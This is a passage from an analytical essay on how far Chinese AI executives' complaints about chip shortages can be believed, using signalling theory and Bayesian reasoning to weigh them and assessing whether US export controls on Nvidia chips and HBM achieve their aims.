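That fits poorly with his claim in the same meeting that the differences between China and the US can be regarded as coming from compute. He did link the two, saying that American labs were ahead in data because they had started earlier, "with more capital and more cards". A lab finds out which data is worth having by training models on it, so a shortage of chips a few years ago could well have delayed the work on data. But that only explains how the gap arose, since more chips in May 2026 would not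 have labelled any data.

It is also odd for a lab to have its best researchers label data. DeepSeek may not have been able to afford enough outside experts, or its researchers may have had too few chips for their experiments, which would have made labelling a sensible use of their time. Liang gave neither explanation. He expected Chinese labs to have the problem fairly well under control within a year, so he saw it as a delay rather than a lasting disadvantage.

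### Learning from stronger models

Chinese labs can save some work and compute by distilling American models. The saving is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. If a model solves a certain type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer has to run about 1,000 attempts to get one solution to train on. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time needs about two attempts, and those run on somebody else's chips. After training on enough of these solutions, the weaker model succeeds more often by itself, so its own reinforcement learning also needs less compute.

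In testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, described distillation as a way for Chinese labs to improve their models "in the face of compute constraints". But distillation can't replace all of the compute, because a lab still has to pre-train a good model of its own. Constantin reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 46 billion tokens. That would be a lot of material for post-training, but only 0.3% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2.

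According to Huxiu, Moonshot's researchers wrote in Kimi K3's technical report that quick gains from letting models think for longer had hidden how little they were scaling up pre-training, and that this was an important reason they had fallen further behind the frontier. Huxiu interprets K3 as a correction to a strategy of catching up through distillation and reinforcement learning. If that is right, Moonshot fell behind partly because it misjudged how to use its chips.

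American labs have made their models harder to distil, which appears to have slowed Chinese labs somewhat. Two people told Reuters about the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and one of them said tougher safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work as well. One unnamed person's account is thin evidence about GLM-5.5, but the Moonshot account makes it more believable.

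After several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. That is more a defence of the practice than a denial that Chinese labs distilled these models. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

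*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) describes how ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models that year and accepted that progress would be slower. ByteDance can do without distillation more easily than Zhipu or Moonshot, since it plans capital expenditure of up to $70 billion. But Zhang made the rule before distillation was very useful, so it doesn't show that labs with plenty of chips lose interest in distillation.

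### Experience and the willingness to take risks

At the summit in January, Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more worried about a shortage of people willing to take big risks than about chips. In May, Liang separately attributed the talent gap to researchers having too few chips for experiments.

Liang's explanation works well for experience. A researcher who could run an experiment every working day would be able to run it only about once a month with a twentieth of the compute. Smaller experiments help, but some problems show up only in large models.

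A chip shortage explains caution about risk less well, and on this point Yao has the stronger argument. A failed experiment does use up more of a small lab's capacity. A trial that occupies 1,000 chips for a month takes a quarter of that month's capacity at a lab with 4,000 chips, and 1% at a lab with 100,000. But if this were the main reason for caution, the Chinese companies with the most chips should take the most risks. In 2024 Liang described nearly the opposite, with DeepSeek designing its own architecture while much larger companies built applications. By his account, early research on continual learning also needs hardly any chips, so a shortage does little to explain a lack of ideas there.

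Liang didn't think China would be short of AI talent for long. When an investor asked about the supply of people who could build on DeepSeek's models, he said every young industry lacks trained staff for two or three years, and gave website builders, server engineers and airline pilots as examples. He said the AI shortage had already eased a lot, including at companies that make models. But people can learn to build websites on an ordinary computer. AI researchers are more like pilots, who can't qualify without hours in an aircraft. If Liang is right that researchers learn from experiments, training more of them won't close the gap in experience unless they also get chips.

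### Nine labs or three

Liang also told investors it was "somewhat wasteful" for so many Chinese companies to build foundation models when perhaps three US companies did.

By a rough calculation, splitting China's compute among many labs could triple the gap between an American lab and a Chinese one. Epoch AI puts American compute at seven times China's. Rhodium's report covers seven Chinese developers and leaves out Tencent and Baidu, so nine is a fair count of the main ones. If three American labs shared their country's compute equally and nine Chinese labs did the same, each American lab would have 7 × 9 ÷ 3 = 21 times as much as each Chinese one, close to the twentyfold gap Liang described. With only three Chinese labs, the gap would be sevenfold, which is the part due to the national shortage in this example.

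In practice, chips aren't divided equally, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have many more than the start-ups. Merging the labs could also reduce the variety of research. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention and Moonshot's work with Muon came from separate teams pursuing different ideas, and other labs could use both methods because they were published. Three larger labs might have missed one of them.

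Liang expected the market to shrink to three or four serious competitors once companies discovered that models weren't very profitable. That would require investors to cut funding, but in 2026 they gave four start-ups about twenty times as much money as the year before. While chips are in short supply, some of that money only helps the labs outbid one another for the same machines.

### If chips were plentiful

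If Chinese labs had enough chips, their dependence on American models would probably ease first, because Zhipu and Moonshot could run much more reinforcement learning of their own. They would still have reason to distil, because copying a good solution takes less compute than finding one. Having many labs would do less harm as long as each could buy the chips it needed. Researchers would gain experience over the following two or three years, if Liang's estimate for other trades applies to them. They might also take slightly more risks once a failed run no longer used up a month of everyone's compute, but the investors and managers who prefer safe projects would remain.

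Data labelling would hardly speed up. Money would run short much sooner than it does now, because DeepSeek could have spent its whole first funding round within six months, as Liang wanted, if it had found willing sellers.

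## What do the speakers gain by saying it, and how far should that count against them?

A founder whose lab is short of money, data or experienced staff may prefer to blame a shortage of chips, because founders are responsible for budgets and hiring but not for US export rules. Complaints about chips could therefore be excuses, but the people who made them also had good reasons to keep quiet, and American politicians have used at least one of the complaints to argue for keeping the controls.

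### Reasons to complain

A chip shortage is a convenient explanation for a lab that has fallen behind. Liang's investors reportedly heard it in May 2026, Tencent's shareholders heard a version in November, and MiniMax's partners heard it in December. The need for an excuse explains Liang's 2024 interview less well. DeepSeek had no outside investors to placate then, and in the same interview he criticised Chinese labs' own methods, which he could not blame on the US government.

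Lin Junyang's complaint at the January summit was partly about how Alibaba divided its chips, so he may have been speaking mainly to his own managers. He resigned less than two months later, though his reasons may have been unrelated to compute.

A shortage also makes good engineering look better. MiniMax mentioned its compute constraints in the title of its M4 announcement, and Moonshot's founders told Reddit users how well they used their limited chips. Both remarks reached developers, their natural audience. Anyone can download an open model and measure how fast it runs, but outsiders can't count the chips that trained it, so a lab that wants to seem efficient can understate its cluster with little risk. This motive is hard to rule out whenever a lab talks about scarcity while promoting a model.

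Liang had a chance to ask the state for help when he met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, his complaint about chips reached someone who could act on it. Four weeks later he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with executives but was not among the speakers, according to VnExpress' *What did China's leading tech executives discuss in meeting with President Xi*. Other researchers have stressed China's weakness to officials without making chips the main issue. Nover reported for GZERO Media in 2024 that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had warned Li of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency", especially because Chinese developers relied on models such as Meta's Llama.

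By May 2026, Liang was reportedly telling investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally and thinks he probably wanted to assure them he would manage the company's finances soundly. He also didn't sound like he was lobbying for more Huawei chips, since he said bigger companies needed them more.

The fundraising motive fits some speakers much better than Liang. A lab seeking money has reason to say it could buy many more chips if it had the cash. In 2024 Liang said that money wasn't the problem and that he wasn't looking for any. In 2026 he reportedly told investors putting in billions of yuan that he might be unable to spend most of the round on chips that year. That would be an odd way to raise money, although an investor might value the honesty.

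Complaining about a lack of chips was a poor way to persuade Washington to relax the controls, though some speakers may have hoped it would work. Such complaints mainly encourage officials who want Chinese labs to fall behind. A lab would do better to say that it is doing fine without the chips, which would make the controls look needless, or to talk about American companies' lost sales, which would make the controls look harmful to the US.

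Liang made his 2024 remark to a Chinese publication, but it did reach Washington. At a House hearing in April 2025, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that American chips gave the US leverage. CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI* quotes Fist as saying that Liang had best summarized the situation, that "the only thing holding them back is access to American chips", though Liang hadn't said "only". Quaggin's *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead* reports that at a later hearing John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, quoted the remark as a reason to expect Chinese companies to get around the controls. If Liang had meant to influence Congress, the effect was the opposite of what a Chinese lab would want.

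### Reasons to keep quiet

A Chinese executive who follows American politics now has a reason not to complain in public. Former White House official David Feith told a Senate committee that Chinese AI leaders' open complaints were among the signs of a policy that was "biting" (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He cited researcher Konstantin Pilz's compilation of such complaints, treated them as admissions, and didn't discuss what the speakers might gain by making them. He also listed Tencent among the companies whose leaders had publicly called limited chip access their major constraint. Tencent had blamed export restrictions for lower spending, but it had also told shareholders in 2025 that it had enough chips to train its models.

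Labs also have reason to keep quiet about a compute shortage because it could worry customers and investors. A business about to build its products on a lab's model wants to know the lab will have enough capacity next year. Zhipu said in January 2025 that being put on a US blacklist would not significantly affect it, and Tencent said in November 2026 that the latest US rule had no impact on its cloud business. Either company might have said much the same even if it had been worried.

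Executives also have a political reason to sound optimistic. On the day Liang met Li Qiang, Xi called for "high-level technological self-reliance", the South China Morning Post reported. An executive who says that China can't manage without Nvidia sounds off-message. But the government also complains about foreign restrictions when that suits it. In June 2026 Li said that Huawei had "long suffered" from them, according to The Standard, while praising Chinese companies for investing so much in technology. Speakers can therefore blame the US for a shortage and stay in line with Beijing, as long as they also say that China will overcome it.

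Some companies may want to hide how they got their chips. In April 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress that if DeepSeek had trained on H100s, it would have an incentive to conceal them, because admitting it would mean confessing to something illegal under US law. He saw strong evidence that DeepSeek had used many H800s, because many of its methods suited chips with slow links, but he noted that this doesn't prove it used nothing else. Other companies may have similar secrets. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median equal to about a third of the country's compute.

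Fear of investigators could lead a company either to keep quiet about chips or to exaggerate its shortage. A company with 10,000 legal chips and 10,000 smuggled ones might avoid the subject, but if someone asks how many it has, the safe answer is 10,000, which makes the shortage look worse than it is.

### Ren Zhengfei predicts a surplus

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said for much of 2025 that chips were not much of a problem. In June, four months after his optimistic remarks to Xi, he told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's individual chips were still one generation behind America's and that the US exaggerated Huawei's achievements. He also said in the interview, which ran on the front page, that there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could match state-of-the-art results by stacking chips and linking them in clusters.

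Journalists could take either message from this. Ma (2025), in *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs*, written for the state-run China Daily, stressed Ren's confidence, while Fortune (2025) presented the interview as a warning against reading too much into Huawei's progress. Schneider (2025), in the annotated translation *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, teased Ren for contradicting himself, but both claims can be true, because a large enough group of weak chips can do as much arithmetic as a smaller group of strong ones. Clustering therefore makes up for low quality but worsens a shortage of chips, since by Liang's estimate it takes about four of Huawei's to match one of Nvidia's.

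Schneider was also suspicious of Ren's modesty. He wrote that Huawei and the Chinese government had "every incentive to sandbag", or pretend to be weaker than they were, so that the Trump administration would think it was giving away little by easing controls on what Chinese chipmakers need. Ren had that incentive, but he doesn't seem to have understated Huawei's position by much, if at all. According to Feith, Huawei's newest chip in June 2026 still lagged Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, and Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. If so, Ren probably overstated Huawei's position when he put it "one generation behind". Feith was arguing for tighter controls, though, so he had a reason to stress the size of the gap.

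Ren went further in November 2025, when he met prize-winning student programmers and their coaches. Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025) records that a doctoral student from Princeton asked him about universities' shortage of compute and how Huawei would cope with restrictions. He replied that there would soon be "a compute surplus, rather than a shortage as many have imagined", and that people working on AI models did not need to worry about compute. He argued that nobody could accurately predict demand for Huawei's future chips. This was a forecast, and he didn't say that Chinese labs had enough chips at the time. Earlier in the meeting, he had called himself an amateur in AI.

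Huawei sells the chips Ren was talking about. It planned to release four new Ascend chips by 2028, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). Ren therefore had a clear commercial reason to say in June that clusters of Huawei chips were good enough. That motive explains his November forecast of a surplus less well, because customers who expect a surplus have a reason to wait for lower prices. Perhaps he wanted to encourage the students or show that US pressure had failed, or perhaps he believed the forecast. Compute became scarcer for most of the next year, and by the time a surplus of servers appeared abroad late in 2026, Chinese labs needed US licences to rent the most useful ones in large numbers.

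### When is cheap talk believable?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company that wants to give her a suitable job. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If the hard job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from what the words normally mean and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

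Most founders are somewhere between these cases. They may want investors to think the chip shortage is a bit worse than it is, because that would excuse falling behind, but few investors will support a lab that sounds hopeless. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that such a speaker can credibly say only that the truth lies within some range, and can convey more as the two sides' interests become more alike.

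A simple version shows why. Suppose that a lab's shortage is a number from 0 (none) to 1 (crippling), that investors consider every value equally likely, and that the founder wants them to believe a number 0.1 higher than the truth and dislikes overshooting that target as much as undershooting it by the same amount. Wolitzky (2024) uses the same numbers in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory and finds that the founder can credibly convey only whether the shortage is below 0.3 ("mild") or above it ("serious"). Investors who hear "mild" will assume the middle of the lower range, 0.15, and those who hear "serious" will assume 0.65. If the true shortage is 0.3, the founder wants them to believe 0.4, which is halfway between, so either message is equally good. With a smaller shortage, "serious" is too much of an exaggeration, so the founder honestly chooses "mild".

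If b is the amount by which the founder wants to exaggerate, the dividing line is where the preferred belief lies halfway between the two beliefs that investors might form:

dividing line + b = ½ × (dividing line ÷ 2 + (1 + dividing line) ÷ 2)

dividing line = ½ − 2b

When b reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero. Every founder then says "serious", so investors learn nothing from the word. If a speaker has a moderate motive to exaggerate, it is reasonable to believe the shortage is serious but to distrust an exact figure such as one-twentieth of American compute.

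Costly signals work differently. Farrell and Rabin credit the economist Michael Spence with the idea that an expensive action can reveal private information. This works if the action would be too expensive for someone making a false claim. Moonshot's pause on new Kimi subscriptions in July 2026 is an example. With its machines nearly full, another subscriber would have slowed the service for everyone else, so turning one away cost little. Had the machines been idle, the pause would have given up easy revenue just after Moonshot launched its biggest model.

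Courts treat some statements as credible because they hurt the speaker. US courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an absent speaker's statement that was "so contrary to the declarant's proprietary or pecuniary interest" when made that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that this exception doesn't cover the parts of a confession that don't hurt the speaker, because liars often mix damaging truths with convenient falsehoods. The same caution is useful with founders, because an embarrassing admission about one model doesn't make the rest of the speech true.

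### Ranking the statements

The ranking below depends mainly on how much a false statement would hurt the speaker. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between the extremes where lying does the speaker no harm and where the speaker cannot lie at all. Most of the statements ranked here also fall between those extremes.

| Rank | Kind of statement | What a false one could cost | Example |
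|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice that turns customers away | Sales | Moonshot, July 2026 |
| 2 | Filing or results call | Lawsuits and penalties | Tencent on its next model, November 2026 |
| 3 | Leaked private meeting | Investors' trust | Liang, May 2026 |
| 4 | Panel | Embarrassment in front of experts | Lin, January 2026 |
| 5 | Interview | Some reputation | Liang, July 2024 |

Notices limiting service rank first as evidence because a company that turns away paying customers loses money immediately, whether or not anyone checks its explanation. But these notices are narrow. Moonshot's, for example, concerned only inference compute. A "sold out" notice can also be good advertising. DeepSeek's limits on free users and Zhipu's limit on new subscribers are weaker signals, because the free users paid nothing and Zhipu may have earned almost nothing on each subscriber.

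Statements to shareholders come next because they carry legal liability, at least when they describe the present or the past. They also have more than one audience. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a public claim can be credible even when neither audience would believe it in private. For example, a company wants lenders to think it is profitable and unions to think it isn't, so it has less to gain from lying in either direction when both are listening. Similarly, a Tencent executive who exaggerates a chip shortage has a better excuse with shareholders but may frighten cloud customers.

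A private meeting removes that check. When Liang spoke to investors, no customers or American officials were supposed to be listening, so he was freer to say whatever would please investors, but also to mention things he would hide from outsiders. Farrell and Gibbons call it subversion when a second audience makes an otherwise honest speaker unreliable, and Washington could easily have had that effect on Liang in public. He reportedly told the investors, for example, that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips". An investor worried about supply would have been glad to hear this, so it wasn't a statement against interest, though it became awkward when it leaked. His remark that he might have to leave much of the money in the bank is better evidence, because it made the investment less attractive when he said it.

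ChinaTalk argues that Liang's conviction is hard to doubt because he has invested so much of his own wealth in DeepSeek. He reportedly put 20 billion yuan into the latest round. An investment that large is a credible signal, but mostly of his belief in DeepSeek and its research. He might have invested just as much if he had 100,000 chips. Liang was also pitching to investors, and "we would be further ahead with more compute" is a flattering explanation for a lag. A confirmed recording of the meeting would have the same place in the ranking, but the transcript is unconfirmed, so it deserves a little less weight, especially where the exact words matter.

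Whether panels are more reliable than interviews is a close call. Lin spoke live in front of people who knew the field and could have contradicted him, while an interviewee can choose a friendly publication and may get to approve the text. But panellists are often too polite to contradict one another, and Liang's 2024 interview is more reliable than most because he wasn't raising money and had little lag to excuse. The speaker's knowledge matters as much as the setting, so Lin deserves more trust on Qwen's compute than on America's.

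### How far should one remark shift belief?

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put numbers on these judgements. It compares how likely a remark would be if the lab were short of compute with how likely it would be if the lab had enough:

odds after the remark = odds before × (chance of the remark if short ÷ chance if not short)

All the percentages in the table below are invented. In each row, the listener starts by thinking there is an even chance that the lab is short of compute.

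| What the listener hears | Chance if short | Chance if not short | Belief in a shortage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint from a founder with a strong motive | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Complaint from a founder with a weak motive | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Notice that stops new subscriptions | 30% | 3% | 91% |

The founder with a strong motive would probably complain whether or not the lab was short of compute, so the complaint hardly changes the listener's mind. A motive makes a remark less informative, but it isn't evidence that the remark is false. Most labs that are short of compute would never issue a notice like this one, but the notice is still persuasive because labs with enough compute would issue one only a tenth as often.

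Suppose five founders with weak motives complain about a chip shortage. If their remarks were independent, each would triple the odds of a shortage, and the listener would end up more than 99% sure that chips are short. But perhaps the 30% in the table comes from a campaign for state support that the whole industry would join. If chips are plentiful, there is then a 30% chance that all five complain and a 70% chance that none does. If chips are short, suppose there is a 90% chance that all five complain. The first complaint raises the listener's belief in a shortage to 75%, and the other four don't change it, because they would follow the first whether or not chips were short.

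Nearly all the speakers work for companies that would benefit from more state help and easier access to Nvidia's chips, and several answered the same moderator on the same stage, so their complaints aren't independent. But no single motive explains everything they said. Lin wanted more compute for researchers, Tencent's president had to tell shareholders about a delay, and Moonshot gave up subscriptions that it could have sold. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if they had all been addressing the same ministry.

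The same arithmetic applies to Ren's denial of a shortage. If he would deny one 90% of the time when there isn't a shortage and 80% of the time when there is, his denial lowers a listener's belief in a shortage only from 50% to 47%. Ren also admitted that Huawei's individual chips were behind America's. That admission deserves more weight, even allowing for Schneider's suspicion, because Huawei was trying to sell its chips.

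## Do the statements show that US export controls work?

Feith told senators that Chinese AI leaders' complaints were a sign of a policy that was biting. That combines three claims, namely that the labs are short of compute, that US controls caused the shortage, and that the shortage does what Washington wants. The leaders' remarks are good evidence of a shortage, at least at DeepSeek, Qwen, Tencent and MiniMax. They are weaker evidence about its cause, since Lin didn't name one, Moonshot and Zhipu pointed to a rush of users, and only Liang and Tencent's management clearly blamed restrictions on chips. The remarks are hardly evidence that the policy serves its purpose, because lab leaders know how many chips they have but not whether a shortage makes the United States safer.

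### Beijing also turned chips away

China's own government also kept Nvidia's chips out of the country. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied building a back door into it. In August, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In September, the regulator told leading technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*.

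Beijing then mostly refused the H200, which Washington had begun to allow in January 2026. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that, according to a US commerce official, only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The same month, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that Beijing would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they told officials how many they wanted and why. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cited analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. This concession is decent evidence of a shortage, because Beijing was trying to build up its own chipmakers and so had a reason to keep refusing.

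In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). AsiaOne reported later that month that Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

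The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, equivalent to 80,000 chips. Either most of the stockpile still belonged to Nvidia or a distributor, or Reuters' sources overstated its size. If the figure is right, Beijing was delaying about 30 times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had in May.

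So who was responsible depends on when a leader was speaking:

| Remark | US rules at the time | Beijing's limits at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, July 2024 | Blocked the H100 and H800 but not the H20 | None known |
| Lin, January 2026 | Washington was easing its H200 policy | Firms under orders to stop buying Nvidia chips |
| Liang, May 2026 | H200 available with a licence | No large H200 purchases approved |
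| Tencent, November 2026 | New licence rule for renting abroad | H200 imports restricted |

Liang's 2024 remark is the clearest evidence that US controls caused a shortage, because Beijing wasn't yet limiting purchases. Tencent's remark in November is nearly as good, because it concerned machines abroad, where Beijing's import limits don't apply. Both governments share the blame for the shortage between those two remarks. Executives' silence about Beijing's part is weak evidence that it played none, because they can criticise Washington freely but take a real risk if they criticise their own government.

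Beijing's limits are also partly a response to Washington's. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. After the US cut off the A100, the H800 and for a while the H20, Chinese officials had good reason to expect it to cut off the H200 too. In that sense, US policy indirectly caused some of the shortage. But in early November 2026, looser US rules on the H200 would have put few extra chips in mainland data centres, while an import permit from Beijing could have let in several hundred thousand.

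### Not enough memory anywhere

Some of the shortage would exist even if neither government had intervened, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was in short supply worldwide in 2026. Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, the world's largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because costs are rising and supply is limited. Early reports said the chip would have a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as a fifth of that.

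When memory supply limits how many chips Nvidia can make, a chip that it can't sell to a Chinese lab goes to another buyer, probably an American company. Lifting the controls would, for a year or two, mostly move compute from American buyers to Chinese ones and raise the price for both. Supporters of the controls would count this as a reason to keep them. But the shortage also means that Chinese labs would still face queues and high prices if Washington lifted all the controls, as American labs do now.

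### What Huawei can make

US rules also restrict the tools and memory China needs to make its own chips, and the evidence of causation is stronger here than in the lab leaders' statements. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the share is no more than 6%.

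The estimate breaks down by the memory each batch uses:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of the total is therefore a chip, the 950PR, that Huawei probably designed to cope with its lack of HBM. It is meant for the part of inference in which a model reads the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic but doesn't need very fast memory. About another third of the total depends on foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share this year. With only Chinese HBM, most of it from CXMT, Huawei's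 output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis in September 2025. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and concluded that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 it made in 2025. Their forecast for Chinese memory was close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips, though that estimate is for a different model. But they were wrong about total production, which nearly doubled. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference, and Huawei built 750,000 chips with it. This is a reason for some caution about estimates that Huawei can't get past a particular bottleneck, including Epoch AI's for 2028.

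Patel and colleagues also report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC's factories or to lithography machines. This is better evidence than a founder's complaint, because a government that can make one request will normally ask for what it needs most. The priorities had apparently changed by July 2026, since the Chinese contacts whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai did raise access to TSMC. The contacts seemed to think this would be easier to get than the best lithography machines.

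So US controls are clearly a major reason why Chinese chips can't fill the gap left by Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimate that without the controls, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. But these analysts favour tighter controls, and their estimate assumes that China would have found HBM for every chip in a year when nobody had enough.

### The case for the controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the best-known version in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released R1, and many people took its low training cost as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of a given level of AI ability was falling quickly everywhere and that DeepSeek's model was roughly in line with that trend. He argued that labs spend such savings on training better models, because more intelligence is worth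 so much, and that efficiency therefore makes chips more valuable.

Amodei expected AI that was smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to build. If China could get them, the US and China would both have such systems, and China might then pull ahead in military uses. If it couldn't, the US and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while, and might be able to make that lead last. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could prevent China from getting millions of chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the policy, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity or on Liang's testimony.

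Other supporters of the controls, such as Fist and Feith, do rely on the lab leaders' statements. Both used them to show that the controls hurt Chinese labs, but gave their own reasons for wanting that effect. The need for those reasons is easy to miss because someone who already accepts Amodei's argument counts a Chinese lab's shortage as success.

Whether the controls work depends on their goal. If the goal is to slow Chinese labs, there is reasonable evidence that they work. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Insiders also expect longer gaps between Moonshot's models. If the goal is for only the US and its allies to have the most capable AI, the controls look much less successful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, and Dan Wang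 estimates the American lead at six to nine months.

The Commerce Department originally justified the controls largely by the danger of Chinese military uses, and the lab leaders' complaints are very little evidence of whether the controls prevent those uses. Running a finished model for a military staff takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model and serving millions of users, and an army can download K3 as easily as anyone else can. Moonshot could therefore be severely short of chips while the People's Liberation Army has all it needs.

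### The case against

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued against the controls for years. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. He also said that Chinese competitors had gained the motivation and government support to develop faster. In April 2026, according to Technopolis News, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Huang's interest is even more obvious than Amodei's, since the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year.

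A related argument is that scarcity has made Chinese labs more efficient. Lin said something close to this in January, and MiniMax's M4 is a good example. Efficiency explains how Chinese labs can build strong models with few chips, but it narrows the gap with American labs only as long as the methods stay private or American labs don't use them. Chinese labs publish most of their methods, and if everyone adopts a technique that halves the compute a model needs, a lab with a twentieth of its competitor's compute still has a twentieth as much.

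Some of the opponents' other arguments are stronger. Critics whom Graylin describes argue that Chinese workarounds become permanent, while the US can change its rules at any time. Several people at Chinese labs also told Graylin that the controls make AI less safe, because labs short of compute cut back on testing. But they benefit from saying so, and they treated safety mostly as complying with government rules, so they might not use extra chips for testing.

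The claim that the controls build a market for Chinese chips now has a lot of evidence behind it. Chi and Xu list examples in the Global Times:

- China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active, entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips.
- The delivery company Meituan completed the training of its LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips in June.
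- ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS series of open models on Chinese chips.
- On 1 December DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend, for anyone to use.

A state-run newspaper will pick successes, and none of these is a leading lab's flagship. Graylin found in July that Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad for their flagships. But the newspaper would have had few successes to list two years earlier.

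Opponents of the controls are wrong to assume that Nvidia could have kept the Chinese market if Washington had let it. James judged in August that the H200 had arrived too late to save Nvidia's position in China. Timing doesn't seem to have been the only problem, because Chinese companies wanted the chips in Hong Kong and Beijing wouldn't let them in. Opponents can plausibly answer that Beijing became so protective only after years of US controls, but if so, lifting the controls now wouldn't undo the damage.

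### Liang as a witness for both sides

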